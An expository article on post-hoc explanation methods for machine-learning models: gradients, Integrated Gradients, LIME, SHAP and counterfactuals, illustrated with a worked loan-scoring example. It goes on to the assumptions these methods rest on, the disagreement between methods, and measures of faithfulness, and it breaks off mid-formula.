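# Criticisms of post-hoc explanations of AI models, and remedies that add few assumptions

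## What a post-hoc explanation is and what it is supposed to do

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a trained AI model gave a particular output. A separate procedure produces it afterwards and leaves the model unchanged. People use these procedures because many models that help decide on credit, medical treatment or bail are too complicated to follow step by step. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, contrasts post-hoc explanations with transparency, which means understanding a model's mechanism. A post-hoc explanation may convey something useful without revealing that mechanism. An interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its computation directly, does not need a post-hoc explanation.

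We treat a trained model as a function $f$ that takes a list of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns an output $f(x)$, usually a number. A feature is one input variable, such as an income, a pixel or a word. A post-hoc explanation procedure takes the trained function and one input, and returns something for a person to read. Most often this is an attribution, a list of scores meant to express how much each feature contributed to the output.

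Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on two features: income $x_1$, in tens of thousands of pounds, and the number of years $x_2$ for which the applicant has held an account. The model is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 5 + 6x_1 + 5x_2 + 2x_1x_2$$

and the bank lends to anyone who scores 60 or more. The last term is an interaction: a year of account history adds more points when income is high. An applicant with £30,000 and two years of history scores 5 + 18 + 10 + 12 = 45, and the bank refuses the loan. Real scoring models have more features and rarely such a tidy formula, but this one is small enough to check every figure by hand.

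### Five ways to explain one refusal

The simplest method computes the gradient, a vector that lists how fast the output changes when each feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For this applicant the rates are $6 + 2x_2 = 10$ points per £10,000 of income and $5 + 2x_1 = 11$ points per year of history. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed such vectors as explanations for any classifier. Each entry's sign gives the direction of the feature's effect, and its size gives the strength. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to image models. They reasoned that, close to a given image, a network's score is roughly a weighted sum of the pixels, with the gradient supplying the weights. A saliency map is a picture of the sizes of those weights.

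A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of an input, which causes trouble when the output levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although that input is the only thing that lifted the output above 0. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a reference input $r$, the input against which the explained one is compared, and adds up gradients along the straight line from $r$ to $x$:

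$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(r + \alpha(x - r))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For image networks, they suggest a black image as the reference. For the loan, the reference can be an applicant with no income and no account history, who scores 5. At a fraction $\alpha$ along the line, income is $3\alpha$ and history is $2\alpha$. The gradient for income is $6 + 4\alpha$, which averages 8 over the line, and multiplying by the distance of 3 gives income 24 points. The gradient for history is $5 + 6\alpha$, which also averages 8, and multiplying by 2 gives history 16 points. The two attributions sum to 40, exactly the gap between the applicant's 45 and the reference's 5. This property, called completeness, holds for Integrated Gradients whenever the function is smooth enough to integrate.

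Some models have no usable gradient, and an outsider may be able to run a model without seeing inside it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) for such cases. LIME fits a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the explained one, either everywhere or, as here, near one input. The procedure has four steps:

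1. Make altered copies of the input by switching off random sets of its parts, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches of an image.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight $\pi_x$ that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear function $g$ with few non-zero coefficients, so that the weighted squared error $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$ is as small as possible. Here $z$ is the altered copy and $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that records which parts are still on.

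The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution. With two features there are only four copies to consider. Let "off" mean zero, and let each switched-off feature halve the weight:

| Income | Years | Model's score | Weight | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | 2 | 45 | 1 | 43.67 |
| £30,000 | 0 | 23 | 1/2 | 25.67 |
| 0 | 2 | 15 | 1/2 | 17.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 1/4 | −0.33 |

The best-fitting surrogate starts at −0.33, adds 26 points if income is on and adds 18 if history is on.

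Shapley values use the same four model scores differently. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Write $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in a set $S$ are present, and $N$ for the set of all $d$ features. The share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

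This is the average amount that feature $i$ adds when the features arrive in random order. With two features, there are two orders to average. If income comes first, it raises the score from 5 to 23, a gain of 18, and history then raises it to 45, a gain of 22. If history comes first, it adds 10 and income adds the remaining 30. Income therefore receives (18 + 30)/2 = 24 and history (22 + 10)/2 = 16. Without the interaction, income would have received 18 and history 10 in either order. The interaction adds 12 points to this applicant's score, and averaging splits them equally, 6 to each feature.

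*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built the method SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this formula. The paper defines $v(S)$ as the model's average output over inputs that share the known values, rather than setting absent features to zero. The scores therefore add up to the difference between the average prediction and the actual one. The paper proves that, among attributions that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the scores sum to the right total, a missing feature receives nothing, and a feature does not lose credit when the model changes so that it contributes at least as much as before. The averages in $v(S)$ are hard to compute, so the paper offers two optional shortcuts, treating the features as independent of one another or treating the model as linear. The number of feature sets also doubles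 with every added feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit of exact calculation at about 20 features, beyond which programs usually sample.

SHAP and LIME are closely related. Lundberg and Lee found weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values. In the loan example, those weights force the surrogate to match the model exactly on the first and last rows of the table, and its coefficients become 24 and 16.

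Integrated Gradients gave the same two numbers, but only because both methods split a simple product evenly. They differ on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Sundararajan and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller value all along the line from the reference to the input, while Shapley values give each feature one half. They regard a preference for either answer as "somewhat subjective".

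A counterfactual explanation contains no scores. It describes a changed input that would have received a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, illustrate it with a refused borrower who earns £30,000 and would have received the loan with £45,000. The same statement is true of the bank's model here, since $f(4.5, 2) = 60$. To find such a point they hold the model fixed and search for an input $x^*$ that reaches the target output $t$ while staying close to the original:

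$$\arg\min_{x^*}\,\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x^*) - t)^2 + d(x, x^*), \qquad d(x, x^*) = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x^*_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The search increases the multiplier $\lambda$ until the model's output is close enough to the target. $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, a measure of how widely it varies across the data, so a change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. The distance also favours counterfactuals that change few features. If the deviation is £10,000 for income and half a year for account history, the nearest counterfactual is the one with an income of £45,000. If the deviation for account history is two years instead, the nearest one leaves income unchanged and adds a little over 16 months with the bank. Both counterfactuals are true of the model, and Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several.

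### Added assumptions

An added assumption is anything an explanation depends on that is in neither the model nor the recorded data. LIME's straight-line surrogate is a clear example. The bank's model has an interaction between features, which a weighted sum of separate features cannot represent. The surrogate therefore gets all four scores in the table wrong, and it gives the applicant with nothing a negative score, although no applicant can score below 5.

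The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out the same mismatch in LIME's original design, where the explained model returns a probability but the linear surrogate can return any real number. Fitting the surrogate to log-odds would fix this, but its coefficients would then describe changes in a quantity further removed from the decision. Squashing the surrogate's output into the range from 0 to 1 would also work, but its coefficients would no longer translate directly into changes in output. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the explained input, and they suggest measuring the surrogate's fit and showing it to the user.

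### Where the methods came from

Automated explanation is older than any of these methods. MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed blood infections, worked from hand-written rules and could list the ones it had used to reach a diagnosis. Models that learn from data have no such rules to list, and by the 1990s researchers were trying to extract rules from neural networks. As late as 2009, Baehrens and colleagues wrote that decision trees were the only classifiers that explained individual decisions. LIME, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all appeared in 2016 and 2017. Counterfactual explanations appeared during a legal dispute over whether European data protection law grants a right to explanation. Some of the mathematics was borrowed. Integrated Gradients, for example, is a cost-sharing rule that economists had known since 1974. Researchers have kept proposing methods,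 and 56 of the 105 works that Sarpong and Commey review introduce one.

### What explanations are for

One purpose of a post-hoc explanation is to help people find a model's errors. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them. After the students saw the explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The group was small, and the students looked at the same pictures twice, so part of the change may come from the second look.

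Scientists hope that explanations of models will lead to discoveries. Baehrens and colleagues explained a model that predicts whether chemical compounds cause mutations, and the features it relied on matched what chemists already knew about toxic groups of atoms. Lipton describes the wider hope that a model's learned associations will suggest hypotheses for experiments. According to *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026), researchers now routinely use explanations this way, seeking insight into the phenomenon behind the data.

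People affected by a decision want other things. A refused borrower may want advice on what to change, or grounds to contest the refusal, and Wachter and colleagues offer counterfactuals for both. The bank may want to justify its decision. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) distinguish justifying a decision, which means giving good reasons for it, from explaining it, which means giving the actual reasons, since the two can differ.

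A post-hoc explanation is also supposed to foster what Lundberg and Lee call "appropriate user trust", which is trust that rises and falls with how trustworthy the model is. An explanation that only makes people more comfortable does not do this.

These purposes can conflict. Freiesleben and König give age as an example. A counterfactual that advises a borrower what to do should not change age, because nobody can become younger. But a borrower who suspects age discrimination needs a counterfactual that does change it.

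### Two separate complaints

Critics of post-hoc explanations make two complaints that are easy to confuse. The first is that the explanations lack validity, meaning that they misdescribe the model. The second is that they lack usefulness, meaning that receiving an explanation does not measurably improve a person's performance on a stated task.

An account of a model can be valid but still useless. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student. A list of all the weights and how they connect would describe the model perfectly, but no student could learn from it why a predicted grade was low.

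The opposite failure is an explanation that is convincing but false. If the bank trained a second program on its loan officers' old letters, the program might turn every refusal into a fluent paragraph about short account histories. Applicants would find the letter believable even if the model had refused them because of their income. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe such text generators and distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation's claims about the model are true, and researchers measure it in several competing ways. Plausibility is the degree to which the explanation looks right to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility also does not depend on whether the model's prediction was correct. Jacovi and Goldberg think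 a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

A false explanation can be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever a text model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept the model's output when words are highlighted and reject it when punctuation is, and their decisions would improve. Yet every highlight would be false, because the highlighted text had nothing to do with the model's output. They therefore advise against using people's performance on a task as evidence that an explanation is faithful.

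## The assumptions built into explanation methods

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both gave the refused borrower 24 points for income and 16 for account history when the reference was an applicant with neither. Other comparisons give different numbers for the same model and applicant. Sarpong and Commey build their survey on this observation, and claim that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They trace the differences between methods to five choices: a value function, a reference, a path, a perturbation distribution and a conservation rule. Few methods need all five. Although they reviewed known methods and did not prove the claim for all possible ones, the effect of each choice is easy to check.

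### What it means for a feature to be absent

Shapley values rest on $v(S)$, the output when only the features in $S$ are present, but a trained model cannot run with an input missing. The choice of value function settles what fills the gap. Two definitions dominate:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

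Here $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. The interventional version, on the left, holds the present features at their actual values and draws the absent ones from the data regardless of those values. The conditional version averages the model's output only over cases that share those values. The two versions are equal if the features are independent.

In this example, the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ ignores its second feature. Both features are 0 or 1, each averages 0.5, and they are always equal. The input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1.

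| Features present | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two definitions give different values when only $x_2$ is present. Because $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, the conditional value is 1. The interventional version draws $x_1$ independently of $x_2$, so its value is 0.5. Averaged over the two orders in which the features can be added, the interventional credits are 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Under the conditional version, whichever feature is added first gets the whole 0.5, so each feature averages 0.25, and $x_2$ receives half the credit even though the model ignores it.

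Users of SHAP can easily confuse its conditional and interventional versions. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but their general-purpose program, KernelSHAP, treats features as independent. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues therefore class KernelSHAP as an interventional method in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) also notes that, in practice, SHAP uses the interventional average to approximate the conditional one.

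### Should an ignored feature get credit?

According to Kumar and colleagues, Merrick and Taly object that it is paradoxical for a feature to receive credit when changing it never changes the output. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues also criticize the conditional version for confusing association with causation, and recommend the interventional version for almost every use.

The argument for the conditional version is that it can reveal discrimination through proxies. Suppose $x_1$ records whether an applicant lives in a certain district and $x_2$ records ethnicity. A lender that refuses everyone from the district, a practice known as redlining, discriminates by ethnicity even if its model ignores $x_2$. An interventional attribution gives ethnicity zero, so an auditor looking for discrimination may well prefer the conditional attribution, which gives it 0.25.

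Because the two features are always equal, the models $f = x_1$, $f = x_2$ and $f = x_1x_2$ give identical outputs for every person who can exist. The interventional credits are (0.5, 0) for $f = x_1$, (0, 0.5) for $f = x_2$ and (0.25, 0.25) for the product. These credits show which features the formula uses, but computing them requires running the model on inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0). Conditional credits avoid those inputs, but they are (0.25, 0.25) for all three models and so cannot distinguish them. Giving credit to $x_2$ in the model $f = x_1$ is false as a claim about what the function computes, but true as a claim about how much the expected output moves when somebody learns $x_2$. The label "feature importance" alone does not specify which claim is meant.

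The same ambiguity affects diagnostics built on Shapley values, such as the Shapley residual, which measures how much a feature's contribution varies with the features already present. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out that the residual reflects interactions inside the model when the Shapley values are interventional, but dependence between features when they are conditional. In the example, $x_1$ has a conditional contribution of 0.5 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, although the model contains no interactions.

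Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the interventional and conditional versions a "catch-22". The interventional version depends on the model's outputs for impossible inputs, and training does little to determine those outputs. The conditional version requires information about how the features depend on one another, in principle for each of the $2^d$ possible feature sets. The explained model does not contain that information, so for most kinds of model, someone has to fit another model to supply it.

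The conditional version also depends on which columns count as features. Adding a third identical column to the example lowers each column's credit to 0.17, although no prediction changes. Copies can also shift credit towards a feature unrelated to them. If $f = ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent coin flips that both came up 1, each gets a credit of 0.375. If the dataset also holds a copy of $b$, then under the formulas of Kumar and colleagues the credit of $a$ rises to 0.417, while $b$ and its copy together get 0.333. Two fairness audits of effectively the same model could thus report different numbers because one counted a redundant column.

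Frye and colleagues proposed a solution in which causes are added before their effects, so that a redundant effect gets no credit. This works if the analyst knows which feature causes which, but that knowledge is an added assumption, and it determines which features get credit. Kumar and colleagues regard the method's sensitivity to such prior knowledge as a significant limitation.

### Reference, path, neighbourhood and conservation rule

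The bank's model and its refused applicant show the effect of the reference, the path and the perturbation distribution.

| Specification | Income | History | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from an applicant with nothing | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Straight line from an accepted applicant (£40,000, three years) | −11 | −12 | −23 |
| From nothing, income rising first | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| From nothing, history rising first | 30 | 10 | 40 |
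| LIME, each switched-off feature halves the weight | 26 | 18 | 44 |
| LIME, each switched-off feature cuts the weight to a tenth | 28.9 | 20.9 | 49.8 |

The explanation depends on which reference the input is compared with. If the reference is someone with zero for both features, both helped the applicant, and income helped more. If it is an accepted applicant who scores 68, both hurt, and the shorter history hurt slightly more. A refused borrower who asks what went wrong probably wants the second comparison, but many programs use zero by default. For images, the reference is usually black. Integrated Gradients multiplies each gradient by the difference between the input and the reference, so a black pixel gets no credit even if it belongs to the object the model recognised.

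The path settles the route from the reference $r$ to the input $x$. For any smooth route $\gamma$ that starts at $r$ and ends at $x$, a path method gives feature $i$ the credit

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\;\partial_i f\bigl(\gamma(\alpha)\bigr)\; d\alpha$$

Here $\partial_i f$ is the gradient's entry for feature $i$. By the chain rule, the integrands for all features add up to the rate at which $f$ changes along the route, so the credits always sum to $f(x) - f(r)$. The route affects only how this total is split. In the loan example, changing the route can reverse the ranking, because all 12 of the interaction's points go to history if income rises first. We cannot use completeness to decide which split is right, because every route satisfies it.

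LIME and its relatives need a perturbation distribution, which defines the altered inputs that count as nearby and how much weight each one gets. If the weight falls more steeply as features are switched off, the surrogate fits more closely around the original applicant, where the interaction is strongest, and both coefficients rise. The analyst must also choose what replaces a missing part, which in an image could be grey, a blur or pixels from another photograph. MAPLE uses real training cases instead of altered copies, and uses an ensemble of decision trees to determine which ones are close. Sarpong and Commey take this as a reminder that closeness is itself a modelling assumption.

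Some methods pass credit backwards through a neural network under a conservation rule. Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides each unit's credit among the units that feed it, so that the total stays constant from layer to layer. Suppose a unit outputs 2 because its inputs contributed 3 and −1, and it has 2 points of credit to divide. The basic rule divides the credit in proportion to the contributions, so the inputs get 3 and −1. A variant boosts positive contributions first. If it doubles them, the inputs get 2.4 and −0.4. Both divisions conserve the total. A related method, DeepLIFT, conserves the difference from a reference output rather than the output itself. Sarpong and Commey note that because these rules operate on the network's internal wiring, some give credit to a feature that the model ignores, and some give different credits to two networks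 that compute the same function.

### The disagreement problem

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic measurement of how much explanation methods disagree in practice. The study began with interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all thought that the raw scores of different methods could not be compared. They were troubled instead when methods gave different top features, ranked them in a different order, or gave them opposite signs. For example, one explanation might show that a past bankruptcy made a loan refusal more likely, while another showed that it made refusal less likely.

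Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these complaints. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two methods have in common. Three stricter versions also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign or both. The other two compare how the methods order a chosen set of features. They applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods, using datasets of criminal defendants scored by COMPAS (a commercial tool that predicts reoffending), German loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

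On a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the features in partly opposite order for multiple defendants. In the news articles, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. How much explanation methods disagree therefore depends heavily on the methods and on what counts as a feature.

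On the COMPAS data, gradient methods that shared assumptions gave similar answers. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and neither method uses a reference. Integrated Gradients agreed with gradient-times-input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value and is a one-step approximation of Integrated Gradients from a reference of zero. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

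Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations, choosing for each pair of methods the defendant on whom the two rankings matched best. Even so, participants judged the explanations to be mostly or completely in disagreement in 68% of responses. When participants favoured one explanation, they often cited the method's theory or publication date, or said that the explanation fitted their intuition. Of the 14 participants who said they met the problem at work, 12 used an arbitrary rule of thumb or had no way of resolving disagreements, which is the source of the paper's best-known figure, 86%.

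Later work has tried to remove the disagreement or explain it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective, so a developer can increase or decrease it. This changes the model rather than the explanation methods, and two methods that agree can still both be wrong. Sarpong and Commey argue that most reported disagreements are expected because the methods compute different quantities. In their view, a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that both methods share a value function, reference, path and perturbation distribution. Before reporting a disagreement, an analyst should check that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, compare their assumptions, and measure the sampling error.

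That principle is a little too strong. If a model only adds up separate effects of its features, every path between the same two endpoints gives the same attribution. The three different splits of the borrower's 40 points therefore prove that the bank's model contains an interaction. The principle is still sound advice for anyone tempted to count how many methods agree and treat the result as evidence, but it doesn't stop a lender that can defend several attributions from choosing the most flattering one.

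### Assumptions about what an explanation is

Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, classify assumptions of another kind. They read the original papers behind well-known methods and asked whether each treats an explanation as something that exists independently of people, and how it proposes to know that the explanation is right. They sort the answers into four philosophical traditions:

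- **Logical positivist:** the explanation exists and calculation delivers it in full. Plain gradients belong here.
- **Contemporary realist:** the explanation exists, but people can reach it only from a particular standpoint, often by testing it on a task. This group includes LIME and SHAP.
- **Interpretive:** people construct the explanation, and it is good if it matches human understanding. LRP is an example, because its original paper defines an explanation as a sum of terms and defends the results largely by how the pictures look.
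- **Postmodern:** there is no explanation of a single input, only of its relation to something else. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT fall here because they need a reference.

Mattioli and colleagues conclude that comparing methods across traditions may be meaningless, and that a field such as medicine should prefer methods whose assumptions match its own. Their sorting helps readers spot what a paper accepts as evidence, but it is a poor guide to what a method computes. For example, SHAP and Integrated Gradients belong to different traditions, yet they gave the borrower identical scores when they used the same reference. Mattioli and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are blurred and that later work may justify a method on new grounds.

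The two classifications also conflict over gradients, which Mattioli and colleagues describe as free of assumptions. A gradient itself is free of them, because it depends only on the model and the input, but ranking features by gradient also depends on the choice of units, which no calculation can settle. The borrower's score rises by 10 points per £10,000 of income and by 11 points per year of history, so history ranks first. If history is measured in months, its gradient drops to 0.92, far below income's.

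### Whether learned paths improve Integrated Gradients

Some researchers have responded to bad assumptions by adding more sophisticated components to explanation methods. With a black reference image, Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from that image to the photograph. The line passes through unnaturally dark pictures, where the classifier's gradients may be unreliable. Several recent methods therefore use an image generator, a network trained to turn random noise into pictures step by step. They trace the photograph back to a noise image and integrate gradients along the generator's curved path between the two. Their inventors report large gains over Integrated Gradients with a black reference.

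Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, observe that such a method changes the reference and the path at the same time. They separate the two by writing any route as a straight line plus a detour:

$$\gamma(\alpha) = (1 - \alpha)\,r + \alpha x + \xi(\alpha), \qquad \xi(0) = \xi(1) = 0$$

Changing the reference $r$ changes the total $f(x) - f(r)$ that the method divides among pixels, while the detour $\xi$ can only move credit from some pixels to others. Optimal transport, one theoretical ideal behind these methods, has no detour. It matches noise images to photographs so that the average squared distance between partners is as small as possible, and its exact solution moves each noise image to its partner in a straight line. A generator that achieved this ideal would therefore give ordinary Integrated Gradients from an unusual reference. Real generators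 only approximate the ideal, so experiments are needed to determine whether their curves help.

Kavak and Wachinger tested two generators, a flow model called PixelDiT and a diffusion model from OpenAI. They explained two classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 1,480 photographs of pets and 1,020 of flowers, and scored the explanations on nine measures. Five measure faithfulness, three measure whether the highlighted pixels lie on the object, and one measures whether the explanation changes when the explained class changes. The controls remove one component at a time. One keeps the generator's endpoints but straightens the path between them. Another also shuffles the noise images, so each photograph gets another photograph's reference. A third discards the generator and draws the reference from random noise. Each row below gives counts from 48 statistical comparisons.

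| Comparison | Generator | First better | No difference detected | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line against learned path | PixelDiT | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Straight line against learned path | Diffusion | 33 | 12 | 3 |
| Shuffled reference against own reference | PixelDiT | 16 | 28 | 4 |
| Shuffled reference against own reference | Diffusion | 17 | 28 | 3 |
| Random noise and straight line against full method | PixelDiT | 23 | 20 | 5 |
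| Random noise and straight line against full method | Diffusion | 40 | 8 | 0 |

The diffusion model's curves clearly did harm, but the PixelDiT result is closer than the paper's conclusion that generative paths are "unnecessary" suggests. Kavak and Wachinger stress that 35 of the 48 comparisons favoured the straight line or showed no difference, but counted the same way, 38 favoured the learned path or showed no difference. The learned path won in all six combinations of dataset and classifier on one faithfulness measure, which checks whether larger scores go with larger changes in output. The shuffling result is harder to dispute. Swapping references between photographs should have hurt if the generator had found a specially suitable one for each, but it mostly made no difference or helped.

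A standard faithfulness test, deletion, removes the highest-scored pixels first and tracks how fast the classifier's confidence falls, with lower scores being better. Integrated Gradients averaged 0.264 with a black reference, 0.136 with the full PixelDiT method and 0.127 with one random-noise reference and a straight path. Most of the improvement came from dropping the black reference. Averaging over 16 noise references lowered the score to 0.090, and this version ranked first among all 15 methods on seven of the nine measures. It uses 16 times as many gradient calculations as the single-path methods, which may explain part of its lead over them. With equal computation, it beat an average of 16 randomly varied paths from one noise reference in 40 of 48 comparisons.

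The best-performing method, Expected Gaussian Integrated Gradients, needs no generator or dataset, but it still depends on a reference and a path. It assumes that random noise can represent missing information. It draws each colour value from a bell curve and clips it to the pixel range, which leaves about a third of the values at one extreme or the other, unlike in a real photograph. It also assumes a straight path from the noise to the photograph, which passes through blends of the two that the classifier was not trained to recognise. The deletion score depends on a choice too, because the test fills removed pixels with the dataset's average colour. Kavak and Wachinger tested only images, where pixels share a fixed range. Because incomes and account histories have no such range, anyone explaining the bank's refusal this way would first have to decide what random noise means for a salary.

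## What faithfulness means and why its measures disagree

An explanation is faithful to the degree that its claim about the model is true. Researchers measure this with many formulas. Kavak and Wachinger, for example, compared attribution methods on five measures. An explanation that scores well on one measure can score badly on another.

### Plausibility, stability and surrogate accuracy

Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no such survey can measure faithfulness, because anyone who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also reject scoring explanations against answers that people have marked as correct, since a faithful explanation of a model's mistake ought to look wrong. Many researchers relied on appearances anyway. In *From Anecdotal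 Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and found that one in three supported it with only hand-picked examples.

Stability means that an explanation changes little when the input or the procedure changes little. An explanation program that gives every applicant the same scores is perfectly stable but usually wrong. If a model's behaviour changes sharply between two similar inputs, a faithful explanation has to change too. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) therefore suggest demanding stable scores only where the model is stable.

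An explanation from a method such as LIME can be false even when the surrogate closely reproduces the model's outputs. People often equate this kind of accuracy with faithfulness, but Potyka and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose a credit model has learned to give low scores to everyone from one ethnic group, and most people in that group have low incomes. A surrogate that uses only income may reproduce the model's scores well, but its coefficients will wrongly suggest that the model ignores ethnicity.

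A surrogate's accuracy also depends on where we test it. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, and chose 50 locations where the network was almost undecided. He fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 random perturbations of each location, then tested it on 4,500 new ones. The mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the explained point, or a typical error of 0.33. The closest region had little effect on the overall average because it contained only 4.3% of the test inputs. Compared with a constant guess, the surrogate reduced the error by an average of 74% overall, but by only 26% near the point. Burger chose points on the decision boundary and fitted these surrogates without LIME's distance weights, so the contrast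 may be smaller in ordinary use.

Two equally accurate surrogates can give different reasons for the same prediction. In another experiment, Burger explained a model's income predictions for 250 people from census data, fitting LIME's surrogate to samples of similar people's records. Shuffling columns of those samples changed the top-ranked feature for 16% to 20% of the people, while the surrogates' average error on real, unseen neighbours stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Drawing the sample again changed the top feature for 8%. With LIME's own perturbations, the top feature differed for 90% and the error rose to 0.0172. A test on fresh inputs can therefore expose a bad surrogate, but passing it does not show that the coefficients are reliable.

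### The case against a yes-or-no standard

Jacovi and Goldberg looked for the assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness and found three:

- **Models:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method is then unfaithful if it explains two such models differently.
- **Predictions:** a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is then unfaithful if its explanations of such decisions differ.
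- **Linearity:** some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Erasing the parts with the highest scores should then change the output.

None of these assumptions holds in general. In the redlining example, $f = x_1$ and $f = x_1x_2$ gave everyone the same output through different computations. The bank's model violates the linearity assumption because its features interact.

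Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to a yes-or-no standard does not depend on finding better assumptions. A single counterexample shows that a method is not always faithful, but confirming that it is would mean checking an enormous number of inputs. An explanation also approximates the model's reasoning and leaves information out, so the two must differ for some inputs. Since every method will eventually fail, calling a method "unfaithful" does not help anyone choose between methods. They propose degrees of faithfulness instead, but leave the formula for others to find. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for one region of inputs but not another.

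The argument works against explanations that are meant to represent a model's whole reasoning process, but it is weaker against narrower claims. For example, the statement "You would have received the loan with an income of £45,000" can be exactly true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the bank's model.

### A reversal by hand

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) begins with three widely used measures. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the output being explained, and let $\phi$ be an attribution. Some explanations only name a set of features $R$. Then $x^R$ is the input with only those features kept, and $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without them.

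$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^R), \qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

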